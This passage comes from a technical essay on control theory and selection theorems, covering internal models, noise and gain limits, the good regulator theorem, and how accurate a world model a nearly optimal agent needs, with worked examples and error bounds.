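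Bin and colleagues also broaden the definition of robustness. The designer picks a long-run property, such as zero error, an error below $\varepsilon$, an error that averages zero, or an error with no component at a given frequency. The controller is robust if that property survives all sufficiently small changes to the plant and its starting states. Whether a controller is robust therefore depends on which changes count as small. If the plant stays linear and the exosystem doesn't change, the classical linear controller keeps the long-run error at exactly zero. But if the plant may change by any small continuous function, then for some problems no smooth controller with finitely many state variables can do this.

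Their counterexample is almost as simple as the heated room:

$$x' = \sin t + u.$$

One oscillator is enough to cancel $\sin t$. But a tiny added disturbance that is a continuous function of $\sin t$ and $\cos t$ can contain $\sin 2t$, $\sin 3t$ and so on, up to any number $N$ of harmonics, in any sufficiently small amounts. Keeping the error at exactly zero means generating every such combination, and Bin and colleagues prove that this takes at least $2N+1$ state variables in the controller and exosystem together. Any given controller has a fixed number of state variables, so it cannot keep the error at zero for every such disturbance once $N$ is large enough, even though the exosystem has not changed.

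A selection theorem that required exact success across all these plants would therefore apply to no smooth, finite-dimensional controller. Leaving the tiny harmonics in place does very little harm, which is why Bin and colleagues conclude that approximate regulation is the right goal for uncertain nonlinear systems. They leave open whether discontinuous or infinite-dimensional controllers could do better in theory, but point out that building one may require approximations that make regulation inexact anyway.

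*Output Regulation by Postprocessing Internal Models* (Bin and Marconi, 2021) simulates a linear internal model with five state variables on two versions of a plant. The error vanishes in the version where the model can generate the required signal, but an error remains in the version where it cannot. Raising the gain from 5 to 8 to 10 shrinks that error without eliminating it.

Astolfi and colleagues quantify this trade-off for a class of nonlinear systems with periodic disturbances. Their controller combines proportional gain $\sigma$ with an integrator and $n$ oscillators, at the disturbance's basic frequency and its multiples. The largest steady error is at most a constant divided by $\sigma$, and the squared error summed over one period is at most a constant divided by $(n+1)^2$. A designer can therefore reduce the error by raising the gain or by using a bigger model with more oscillators.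 With infinitely many oscillators the error goes to zero, but Astolfi and colleagues can no longer guarantee exponential convergence, which makes the result less useful when the error must be small by a deadline.

All these definitions still concern the long run, so a controller that spends its first year ten degrees off target can satisfy any of them. For an agent with a short episode, a bound on the eventual error is useful only with a bound on how long the agent takes to reach that error.

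In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) identify the model's parameter values as the main difficulty. Exact regulation requires the internal model to match the outside process exactly. They call this calibration and consider it unrealistic for a variable environment such as a nervous system, where there may be no true parameter value to match. Integral control avoids the problem because the equation $u' = 0$ has no parameters to get wrong, which they think helps explain its success in industry. For other signals, reducing the error requires either higher feedback gain or more calibrated parameters.

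Sepulchre and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by changing what counts as success. A controller could regulate discrete events, such as a neuron's spikes, and leave the voltage between them alone. In one simulation, input from another neuron would trigger unwanted spikes. The controller prevents them by sending an inhibitory current through a model of the interfering connection, even when the model's parameters are deliberately wrong by various amounts. Sepulchre and colleagues say that no theory of event regulation exists yet. The idea is appealing for AI agents because many of their tasks specify an outcome but not how to reach it. However, the controller in this simulation still contains a rough copy of the disturbance's source, so the result shows that the model can be inaccurate, not that the controller can work without one.

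### What high gain costs

Using high gain in place of a model has serious drawbacks in real systems, and the most immediate is noise. If the thermometer reading flickers by 0.1 degrees, a controller with $K = 99$ makes the cooling flicker by 9.9 units, about ten times the cooling that a heat source of size 1 requires. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general constraint. The loop multiplies the effect of a disturbance by $S = 1/(1+L)$, while $T = L/(1+L)$ (unrelated to the horizon above) governs how measurement noise reaches the output. Since $S + T = 1$ at every frequency, no loop can make both small at the same frequency. Noise tends to be fast, so designers usually want the loop gain $L$ to be low at high frequencies.

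Astolfi and colleagues compared high gain with an internal model in simulations of a nonlinear system whose disturbance had a period of one second. The table shows the largest error over one period, after the system had settled.

| Controller | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 2 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Gain 20 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Gain 40 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Gain 2 and an integrator | 0.31 | 0.39 |
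| The same with 2 oscillators, exact frequency | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| The same with 2 oscillators, frequency 1% off | 0.084 | 0.24 |
| The same with 2 oscillators, frequency 5% off | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| The same with 4 oscillators, exact frequency | 0.00000003 | 0.17 |

Doubling the gain from 20 to 40 nearly halves the error without noise but slightly increases it with noise. In the noisy runs, a model whose frequency is 5% off still has a smaller error than every high-gain controller. Noise also limits how small the error can get with even the best models, and going from two oscillators to four hardly helps. The exact figures mean little because they come from one invented system, but the pattern follows from the general constraint.

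Actuators impose another limit. If the room is two degrees too warm, the controller with $K = 99$ commands 198 units of cooling, which no ordinary cooling unit could supply. *Fundamental Limitations* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Automatic Control LTH, lists control signal limits, noise and model uncertainty among the factors that restrict a loop's bandwidth, roughly the range of frequencies it can control. An internal model lets the controller make gentler corrections, but it cannot help if the disturbance is larger than the actuator can cancel.

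The remaining cost comes from delays in the loop. Suppose $L$ is stable and falls off at high frequencies at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$, as most physical loops do. Bode's integral theorem, which Chen, in *principles of feedback design*, states for stable loops, then gives

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

At frequencies where the loop reduces disturbances, $\ln|S|$ is negative, so at other frequencies it must be positive and the loop must amplify them. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. It does not occur in the heated room, because the loop gain $K/(s+1)$ falls off only as $1/\omega$, and the integral is $-\pi K/2$. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, relate the integral to how much faster the closed loop is than the open one. In the room, feedback raises the rate of decay from 1 to $1+K$, and this increase is the $K$ in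 the integral.

High proportional gain is no longer a good substitute for integral control if the cooling unit has a lag of six minutes. With $K = 99$, the loop still reduces a constant disturbance to 1%, but it triples a disturbance with a period of about twelve minutes. If the thermometer also has a six-minute lag, any gain above about 24 makes the loop unstable, so proportional control cannot get the steady error below about 4%. The gentle integral controller remains stable with both lags and still brings the steady error to zero.

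Because of the waterbed effect, reducing disturbances over a wider band requires much more amplification elsewhere than reducing them further within a narrow one. Reducing disturbances to 1% over a band 10 radians per hour wide contributes $-46$ to the integral, which amplification elsewhere must balance. Over a band 0.01 radians per hour wide, the contribution is only $-0.046$. Even $S = 0$ at a single frequency contributes a finite amount, so exact cancellation there can require little amplification elsewhere. In a loop with lags and noise, a controller that has to meet a tight tolerance will therefore tend to concentrate its gain near the disturbance's frequency. Such a controller contains something close to an internal model, though not necessarily an exact one.

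Concentrated gain is slow, however. In the room with both lags, a proportional controller with $K = 9$ settles at an error of 10% within about two hours, while the integral controller takes nearly nine hours to reach the same error. High gain is therefore the better design for a three-hour run where a 10% error is good enough, but proportional control is not an option for a week-long run with a 1% tolerance.

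## What remains of the exact-optimality theorems when the agent is only nearly optimal?

Some selection theorems don't rely on long-run success. They concern a single decision or hold for any horizon, and they assume that the agent is exactly optimal. Real agents are not exactly optimal, so the practical value of these theorems depends on how quickly their conclusions weaken as performance drops.

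### What the good regulator theorem proves

The oldest of them is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in some state $S$, a regulator that takes an action $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that depends on both. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if it is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower $H(Z)$.

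Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulators always take the same action when the system is in the same state. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes less evenly spread, which would lower their entropy. But an optimal regulator already minimizes that entropy, so all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. A simpler regulator could use just one of them.

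Conant and Ashby's proof does not involve time. They note that if the system's statistics drift slowly, the theorem applies to any period over which the statistics are nearly constant. The proof uses exact optimality only once, in the assumption that the entropy was already minimal.

The paper has over 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but its conclusion is much weaker than its title suggests. A "model" here is any regulator whose action is a function of the system's state, including a constant function. A hand brake that is always on keeps a parked car still whatever the slope, so it is an optimal regulator and counts as a model of the hill. A regulator that simply repeats the state it sees also counts. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading on any mathematics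 paper Wentworth had seen. Thobani's complaint that the internal model principle defines a model too permissively also applies to this theorem. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, but call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. A street lamp that is on every day and off every night is always wrong, so its outcome has zero entropy. One reader made a similar objection in a comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*: if streets tend to fill with rubbish, a regulator can minimise entropy by doing nothing, because they will then reliably be full of it. Another reader replied that "good" means only good at keeping the outcome regular. Wentworth suggested defining the outcome so that lower entropy corresponds to higher expected utility, but agreed that the 1970 proof does not work with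 that construction.

People often cite this theorem together with the internal model principle, but Conant and Ashby had a different kind of controller in mind. They considered error feedback primitive because it can correct an error only after the error occurs. They preferred regulators that sense the cause of the disturbance, as a cow's skin senses cold air before the blood cools. In the heated room, such a regulator would measure the heat source and set $u = -d$, which is the controller that the internal model principle excludes because it isn't robust.

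### The information that a given error rate requires

For a regulator that is only nearly optimal, it is easier to ask how much information it needs. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that applies to every controller, good or bad. It uses the mutual information $I(S;R)$, which is the average number of bits that the regulator's action reveals about the system's state. In Conant and Ashby's notation, the bound is

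$$H(S) - H(Z) \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(S;R),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve without observing the system. Any further reduction costs at least one bit of information per bit of entropy.

Suppose it is equally likely to be night ($S = 1$) or day ($S = 0$), and let $R$ be 1 if a street lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The outcome is $Z = S \text{ xor } R$, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if the lamp is wrong. A lamp that ignores the sky is wrong half the time whatever it does, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}} = 0$. Now let a light sensor copy $S$ into $R$ with a 1% error rate. The entropy of the outcome is

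$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}.$$

The lamp has reduced the entropy, initially 1 bit, by 0.919 bits. This requires at least 0.919 bits of information about the sky, which is exactly how much the lamp has.

In this case, $S$ and $Z$ determine each other once $R$ is known, so both have entropy $H(S) - I(S;R)$ given $R$. Ignoring $R$ cannot lower the entropy of $Z$, so $H(Z)$ is at least this large. To prove the general case, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treat a controller with a sensor as a collection of blind controllers, one for each possible reading. Each acts only on the states that fit its reading and can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ of entropy, so the rest of the reduction has to come from the readings.

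The required information falls smoothly as performance gets worse. A lamp that is wrong 10% of the time needs 0.53 bits, one that is wrong 25% of the time needs 0.19, and one that is wrong half the time needs none. The fall is steepest near perfection, where the first 1% of errors removes 8% of the requirement. For the hand brake, the bound is zero, as it should be, because a blind controller already achieves the whole reduction.

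*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the bound to the wider class of convex cost functions. But the bound still covers only a single step, and the information it measures is about the system's current state. For example, the lamp's sensor detects whether it is dark now, and the lamp does not need information about how night follows day.

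Over many steps, the bound can require the controller to keep gathering information. Touchette and Lloyd apply it to chaotic systems in which every available action stretches small uncertainties. If each step doubles the uncertainty, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop it from growing. Over a limited time, however, the controller can rely on its initial information. If its initial estimate of the position is accurate to within a millionth of the permitted range, the uncertainty stays within that range for 19 steps without an observation.

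### Keeping a summary for an unknown task

Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't specify what form the information takes. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem does, but it assumes the regulator is optimal. The regulator receives data $X$ about the system and keeps only a summary $M$. It then receives a second input $Y$, which determines which of many "games" it has to play, and chooses its action based on $M$ and $Y$.

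Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays every game optimally and that $M$ contains as little information as this allows. He also assumes that the games are varied enough that whenever two sets of data justify different probabilities for the system's state, at least one game has different best moves under the two. He concludes that $M$ is equivalent to the posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states after seeing $X$.

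A minimal summary $M$ distinguishes two sets of data exactly when they justify different posteriors, because some game then requires different moves, whereas the same moves are best for data that justify the same posterior. A constant $M$ is therefore no longer enough, unless the data never change the posterior.

If the regulator only has to be nearly optimal, its summary only has to encode the posterior approximately. Suppose the system is tomorrow's weather and each game offers a ticket that costs $c$ and pays 1 if it rains. If the chance of rain is $p$, buying the ticket has an expected profit of $p - c$, so the regulator should buy whenever $p$ is above $c$. Suppose also that the summary does not distinguish days with $p = 0.70$ from days with $p = 0.71$. A regulator that does not randomise must treat a ticket priced at 0.705 the same way on both, and on one of them its expected profit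 is 0.005 lower than the best choice would give.

An optimal regulator cannot accept even that loss, so its summary must separate all values of $p$. If the regulator may lose up to $\delta$ on any ticket, the summary only has to separate values more than $2\delta$ apart. For $\delta = 0.005$, a hundred classes of equal width are enough, and storing the class takes under 7 bits. For $\delta = 0.05$, ten classes are enough. The rounded posterior is still useful for almost any bet. But the argument works only if the tolerance holds at every price, since a regulator that never saw prices near 0.7 could ignore differences there.

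The assumption that $M$ is minimal is harder to justify for trained agents. Without it, the regulator could store all its data and never compute a posterior. One reader of Wentworth's post proposed a looser version for neural networks, in which a network stores information about the aspects of the system that its training so far has made relevant. That seems plausible, but it is a conjecture about training and does not follow from the theorem.

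### A theorem that admits doorstops

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop both optimality and simplicity in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Their agent and environment are deterministic and move in discrete steps. The observer picks a set of good states, for example all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside.

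Every such agent has a model in much the same sense as the controllers of Baltieri and colleagues. The agent and environment never leave a certain set of joint states, and each agent state counts as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. If the belief is true now, the joint state is in the set and will still be there at the next step, so the agent's next belief will also be true. The beliefs therefore change like those of a careful reasoner who rules out possibilities after each observation and sometimes forgets a detail. They also always imply that the current state is good.

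This version handles a margin for error well, because the observer can make the good set as wide as they like. Such a margin was a problem for the internal model principle because the controller might have to keep reacting to noise, but here the agent can react to its sensors as much as it needs to.

However, the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore only one belief, that the environment is somewhere in the set that the pair never leaves. This belief is true and never changes. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, would change with every clue, and they say that many systems of interest lie in between. They also stress that the model depends partly on the observer, who chose the good set and the interpretation. The theorem therefore covers far more agents than Wentworth's does, but we learn much less about any of them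 from it alone.

Unlike the other theorems here, this one requires success forever. A thermostat whose battery lasts 100 steps and is never replaced fails the definition from every starting state. But for a fixed horizon, the same argument works with beliefs that depend on the number of steps left. With $k$ steps to go, the thermostat's belief would be that the room is in range and the battery has charge for at least $k$ more steps. If that is true now, the corresponding belief for $k-1$ steps is true at the next step. Occasional random failures are harder to include, and Virgo and colleagues write that it is not obvious how to extend their result to systems that involve chance.

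### What one optimal policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask about the environment's dynamics instead of its current state. The environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, and an observer starts out knowing none of the transition probabilities, so that all possible environments are equally likely. The observer then learns a policy that is optimal for some known reward function. The policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and the reward depends on the state and is not the same everywhere. Harwood and colleagues prove that the observer gains exactly

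$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

about the environment. For an environment with five states and two actions, like the row of squares, that is 5 bits.

The proof uses a symmetry between any two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. In every state where they choose different actions, we swap the effects of those two actions. This turns each environment into another one, in which $\pi'$ moves through the states exactly as $\pi$ did in the original. If $\pi$ was optimal in the original environment, $\pi'$ is therefore optimal in the new one. The swap only rearranges the probabilities, so it does not change the volume of a set of environments. The two policies are therefore optimal in equally large shares of all environments.

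There are $m^n$ policies and ties are negligible, so each policy is optimal in a fraction $1/m^n$ of environments. Ties are negligible because the difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities (one given by a power series near every point). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, and Harwood and colleagues construct an environment in which the two policies differ in value. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the environment down to one of $m^n$ equally large sets, which provides $\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m$ bits of information.

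The horizon does not affect this number. The symmetry requires only that a policy affect the value through the state transitions it produces, which holds for a sum of rewards over $H$ steps, a discounted sum and a long-run average. A policy that is optimal over two steps carries as many bits as one that is optimal over an infinite horizon, although the bits may be about different features of the environment.

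There is one exception. If the agent acts for a single step and never starts in some of the states, the policy's choices in those states never matter, so ties are common. With two steps, almost every environment gives the agent some chance of reaching every state, and any chance at all is enough to break the tie. (With a finite horizon, the best action may also depend on how many steps are left. The theorem compares only policies that ignore this.)

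A policy of this kind takes exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits to write down, one choice among $m$ for each state, so it cannot carry more information than that. The theorem shows that all of those bits are information about the environment. But an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has almost 10 million free transition probabilities, and its optimal policy carries only 3,322 bits, enough to record about 500 of them to two decimal places. Harwood and colleagues extend the proof to any starting distribution for the observer that treats the actions alike, but an observer who already suspects which actions are best learns less from the policy.

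The exact-optimality theorems do not cover nearly optimal agents. The paper's conclusion lists as an open question whether one can bound the information in terms of the agent's shortfall $\delta$.

### A tolerance in the simplest case

A choice between two actions shows what such a bound might look like. Let each action have an unknown chance of success, anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. If we learn that action 1 is the better one, we rule out half of the possibilities and gain 1 bit. If we learn only that its chance of success is within $\delta$ of the best, the fraction of possibilities that remains is

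$$1 - \frac{(1-\delta)^2}{2},$$

and the gain is the negative logarithm of this fraction. For $\delta = 0.1$ the fraction is 0.595 and the gain is 0.75 bits. For $\delta = 0.5$ it is 0.875 and the gain is 0.19 bits. With regret as a fraction of the best possible chance, the gains are somewhat larger, 0.86 bits for $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.42 for $\delta = 0.5$.

These figures apply to an observer who knows only that the chosen action is good enough. An observer who also knows how the agent decides close cases can learn more. If the two chances differ by more than $\delta$, which happens with probability $(1-\delta)^2$, the guarantee determines the agent's choice. Otherwise the agent may toss a coin, and the result is independent of the environment. Such an agent's choice carries an average of $(1-\delta)^2$ bits about the environment, the minimum for any agent with the same guarantee.

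| Tolerance $\delta$ | Gain from knowing that the action is within $\delta$ of the best | Least information the agent's choice can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

For $n$ separate choices of this kind, each with the same guarantee, the minimum is $n(1-\delta)^2$ bits. So in this very simple world, a small tolerance reduces the required information only a little, and the reduction comes from near-ties. Exact ties have no volume, so the exact theorem can ignore them, but with $\delta = 0.1$ near-ties make up 19% of all cases.

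Near-optimality can weaken the theorem's conclusions much more in a longer task, because the tolerance usually applies to the agent's total reward rather than to each choice. Suppose an agent enters a certain state in only one episode in 1,000. Even if it lost all its reward in those episodes, its total would fall by only about 0.1%. An exactly optimal agent must still choose the right action there, so the theorem applies fully to that choice. An agent with a regret of 0.1% can do anything in that state, so its choice there may carry no information. A nearly optimal policy is therefore mainly informative about states that the agent visits often or where a mistake loses a lot of reward.

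### Causal knowledge from robust decisions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) obtains much more than a few bits per state because it assumes the agent is competent under a very large set of changes to the environment. It describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to their direct effects, and the probabilities of each variable given its causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, as when a hospital cures one disease in every patient on a ward. The agent learns which intervention has taken place and makes one decision. Its utility depends on that decision and the environment.

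By one exact-optimality theorem, an agent's optimal decisions under all local interventions, and random mixtures of them, determine the causal network, at least for all variables that affect the utility. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that does not depend on the others. The agent need not observe all the variables, but it must decide optimally under interventions on all of them.

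Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat patients for a disease $Y$ that no test can detect. The utility is 1 for treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. On a ward where the hospital has cured everyone of another disease $X$, an unknown share $\theta$ of patients has $Y$, and the doctor treats nobody. Now mix the groups, so that a patient comes from this ward with probability $q$ and otherwise certainly has $Y$. The chance that the patient has $Y$ is

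$$1 - q(1-\theta),$$

and an optimal doctor stops treating when this falls below one half, at $q = 1/(2(1-\theta))$. If the doctor switches at $q = 0.625$, then $\theta = 0.2$. An observer can therefore find the frequency of a hidden disease from the doctor's decisions alone. On a hypothetical ward where an experimenter has given everyone $X$, the same procedure yields a second frequency. If the two differ, $X$ is a cause of $Y$.

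Richens and Everitt locate the switching point by sampling values of $q$ at random, so their estimate becomes exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. With 1,000 samples, the standard error in this example is about 0.015. If the doctor is optimal, repeatedly halving the range would be much quicker, locating the switching point to within 0.001 in ten questions. Exact recovery of the network therefore requires unlimited observation, even though the theorem doesn't require infinite time from the agent.

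Richens and Everitt then allow the agent to fall short of optimal. They measure regret as a difference in expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, not as a fraction of the best possible utility. A doctor with regret of up to $\delta$ may switch anywhere between $0.625(1-\delta)$ and $0.625(1+\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the observer's estimate of $\theta$ lies between 0.192 and 0.208, and for $\delta = 0.1$ between 0.11 and 0.27. The error here is about $0.8\delta$. They prove that in general the error in every probability is zero at $\delta = 0$ and grows linearly while $\delta$ is small.

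The observer can no longer distinguish some weak causal links from estimation errors, so those links are lost. If curing $X$ lowers the frequency of $Y$ from 0.25 to 0.20, the decisions of a doctor with $\delta = 0.01$ are precise enough to establish the link, but with $\delta = 0.1$ they may not be. The procedure includes an arrow only if the error ranges do not overlap, so the resulting network can lack real arrows but contains no false ones.

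Linear growth is reassuring only if the slope is moderate. To estimate a variable's probabilities, the proof divides by how much that variable changes the difference in utility between two decisions. If that amount is 0.01, a regret of 0.01 can produce an error of 1, the full range of a probability. The exact theorem holds for "almost all" environments because it fails only where such quantities are exactly zero. In the many environments where they are close to zero, like the near-ties in the two-action example, the exact theorem still holds, but the approximate one may give no useful estimate.

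### How demanding the assumptions are

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and the list of variables. It also assumes that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment, since an agent with such a policy would have nothing to learn. The most demanding assumption is that the same regret bound holds under every local intervention and every mixture of them, which together form an infinite family. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some less complete causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

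The approximate version was tested on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables, one of which causes the other. The task was to recover the causal direction and the joint probabilities from a simulated agent's decisions. The agent chose at random wherever the worse decision was within the regret bound. With a regret bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the correct direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors appeared to grow more slowly than linearly with the regret bound.

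This is encouraging, but random mistakes mostly cancel out, because the range in which the agent may choose either way extends equally far on both sides of the true switching point. An agent that always leaned the same way, like a doctor who treats whenever in doubt, would shift the estimate by the full amount that the bound permits. Trained agents may well have such systematic biases, and the experiment did not include any.

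The result also limits how an agent could become this robust. Data on how often two diseases occur together generally cannot show which one causes the other. If an agent's training data leave the causal direction open, no training method can guarantee good decisions under every intervention, however much data there is. The agent would need experiments, data from altered environments, or further assumptions that happen to be true. Conversely, Richens and Everitt prove that an approximate causal model is enough for low-regret decisions, with regret growing linearly with the model's error. For small errors, a good causal model and robust decisions therefore imply each other.

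The theorem leaves out most control tasks because it assumes that the decision does not change the variables that determine the utility. Diagnosis and classification usually fit this assumption, but driving a car does not. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption mainly simplified the proofs, and in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to tasks in which the decision affects the environment. The 2025 theorem of Richens, Abel and colleagues also covers agents that act on their environment, but uses multi-stage goals instead of interventions.

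## How accurate a world model does success at multi-stage goals require?

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent is good at every goal up to a certain complexity. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must always see the current state and be able to get from any state to any other. The row of five squares meets all the conditions on the environment as long as $p_R$ and $p_L$ are both above zero.

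### Goals built from sub-goals

A sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and when the agent must reach one of them. The time is either "Now" (the current step), "Next" (the following step) or "Eventually" (any later step, with no deadline). Richens and colleagues left out goals such as "be there in exactly three steps" because these would require much finer control over the environment.

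A sequential goal is an ordered list of sub-goals. The agent turns to each sub-goal as soon as it has achieved the one before, and if it misses a "Next" sub-goal, the whole sequence fails. On the row of squares, reaching an end and then being in the middle one step later is an "Eventually" sub-goal followed by a "Next" sub-goal, so the agent gets only one try at the jump back.

A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot weighs the chance of a successful repair against the chance of finding an engineer. The depth $n$ of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

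The competence premise is that the agent follows a deterministic policy and has regret of at most $\delta$ on every goal of depth at most $n$. It doesn't restrict how the agent was trained or built, or require the agent's preferences to be consistent.

### A series of forced bets

Suppose an observer wants to know $p_R$, the chance that a move right from the middle square works, and the true value is 0.8. A trial consists of returning to the middle and trying to move right. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

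- Open with a move to the right, and then complete ten trials of which at most $k$ work.
- Open with a move to the left, and then complete ten trials of which more than $k$ work.

The opening move only places the bet and counts as one sub-goal. Each of the ten trials takes two more, one for getting to the middle and moving right and one for the outcome, so the goal has depth 21.

After the opening move, the agent cannot influence how many trials succeed. It can only keep returning to the middle, and a sensible agent returns each time with probability 1 because it has no deadline and can reach every square. To prove that no strategy does better, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back to the middle. Adding an action cannot lower the best possible chance of success, and walking back achieves the same chance as the imaginary action. The best chance for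 each alternative is therefore the same as in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time.

| $k$ | At most $k$ of the ten work | More than $k$ work |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

As the observer raises $k$, an optimal agent's first move changes from left to right between $k = 7$ and $k = 8$. An observer who knows that the agent is optimal can infer from this change alone that $p_R$ is between about 0.74 and 0.84.

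An agent with regret $\delta$ may choose the worse alternative only if its probability is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the better one. The ratio of the worse probability to the better is 0.48 at $k = 7$ and 0.60 at $k = 8$, so an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must also switch at 8. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may still open to the left at $k = 8$ and switch at 9, in which case the observer would estimate $p_R$ as 0.9. Any agent with $\delta$ below 1 must switch by $k = 10$, because the second alternative then requires more than ten successes out of ten, and such an agent may not choose an impossible alternative over a possible one.

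In general, let $p$ be the transition probability, $X$ the number of successes in $m$ trials and $k^*$ the value at which the agent switches. The agent's choices at $k^*-1$ and $k^*$ imply that

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0$ the right-hand side is one half, which makes $k^*$ a median of $X$. It is 0.47 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.09 for $\delta = 0.9$, so a less competent agent can switch further from the middle of the distribution. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution can have far from its mean, then gives

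$$|k^* - mp| \le \sqrt{\frac{mp(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Dividing by $m$ turns this into a bound on the error of the estimate $k^*/m$.

The observer only needs to find two neighbouring values of $k$ between which the agent's choice changes. With 50 trials, repeated halving finds such a pair in about six questions. But the premise must hold for whichever goals the halving reaches, and each transition has its own set of goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) put the number of goals needed for a whole environment at the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 100, that is 200,000 goals.

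### The bound at finite depth

Since $m$ trials take a depth of $n = 2m+1$, the theorem reads

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate. The bound is widest at $p = 0.5$:

| Goal depth $n$ | Regret $\delta$ | Largest error at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.071 |

At depth 10 the theorem is nearly useless, since the true value behind an estimate of 0.5 could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.75. (Ten sub-goals allow only four whole trials, so strictly the proof gives an error of 0.26.) Halving the error takes four times the depth. To guarantee an error of 0.01 with $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must be competent on goals with more than 5,500 sub-goals.

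The bets often give a more accurate estimate than the formula guarantees, because the formula uses Chebyshev's inequality, which has to cover every possible distribution. With 50 trials, $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the exact binomial probabilities imply that the agent can switch anywhere from 20 to 30, so the estimate is off by at most 0.10, less than half the formula's bound.

The formula is also too pessimistic for very good agents. Going from $\delta = 0.1$ to $\delta = 0$ lowers it by only 5%, although an optimal agent switches exactly at a median, which is never more than one success away from $mp$. Richens and colleagues therefore give a separate result for small $\delta$ and large $n$, where the error scales as

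$$O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt n}\right) + O\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

The $1/n$ term comes from rounding to whole numbers of successes and from approximating the binomial distribution by a bell curve. The other term comes from the agent's regret. For $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 trials, these constants give an error of about 0.004, compared with 0.017 from the general formula. At 50 trials the two errors differ little.

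For any fixed $\delta$ below 1, the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows. Levine (2026) points out in the survey *Math for AI safety* that this holds even for agents that usually fail. But the agent has to keep the same $\delta$ at every depth, which gets harder as goals get deeper because shortfalls multiply along a chain of sub-goals. An agent that reaches 90% of the best possible chance of success on a short task reaches only about 10% of it when it has to complete the task 22 times in a row, so its regret is about 0.9.

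Lu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for every $\delta$ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which its regret exceeds $\delta$. An imperfect agent of this type can therefore satisfy the premise at a fixed $\delta$ below 1 only up to some finite depth $n$, so the useful part of the theorem for that agent is the number in the table, not the limit.

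### Rare transitions

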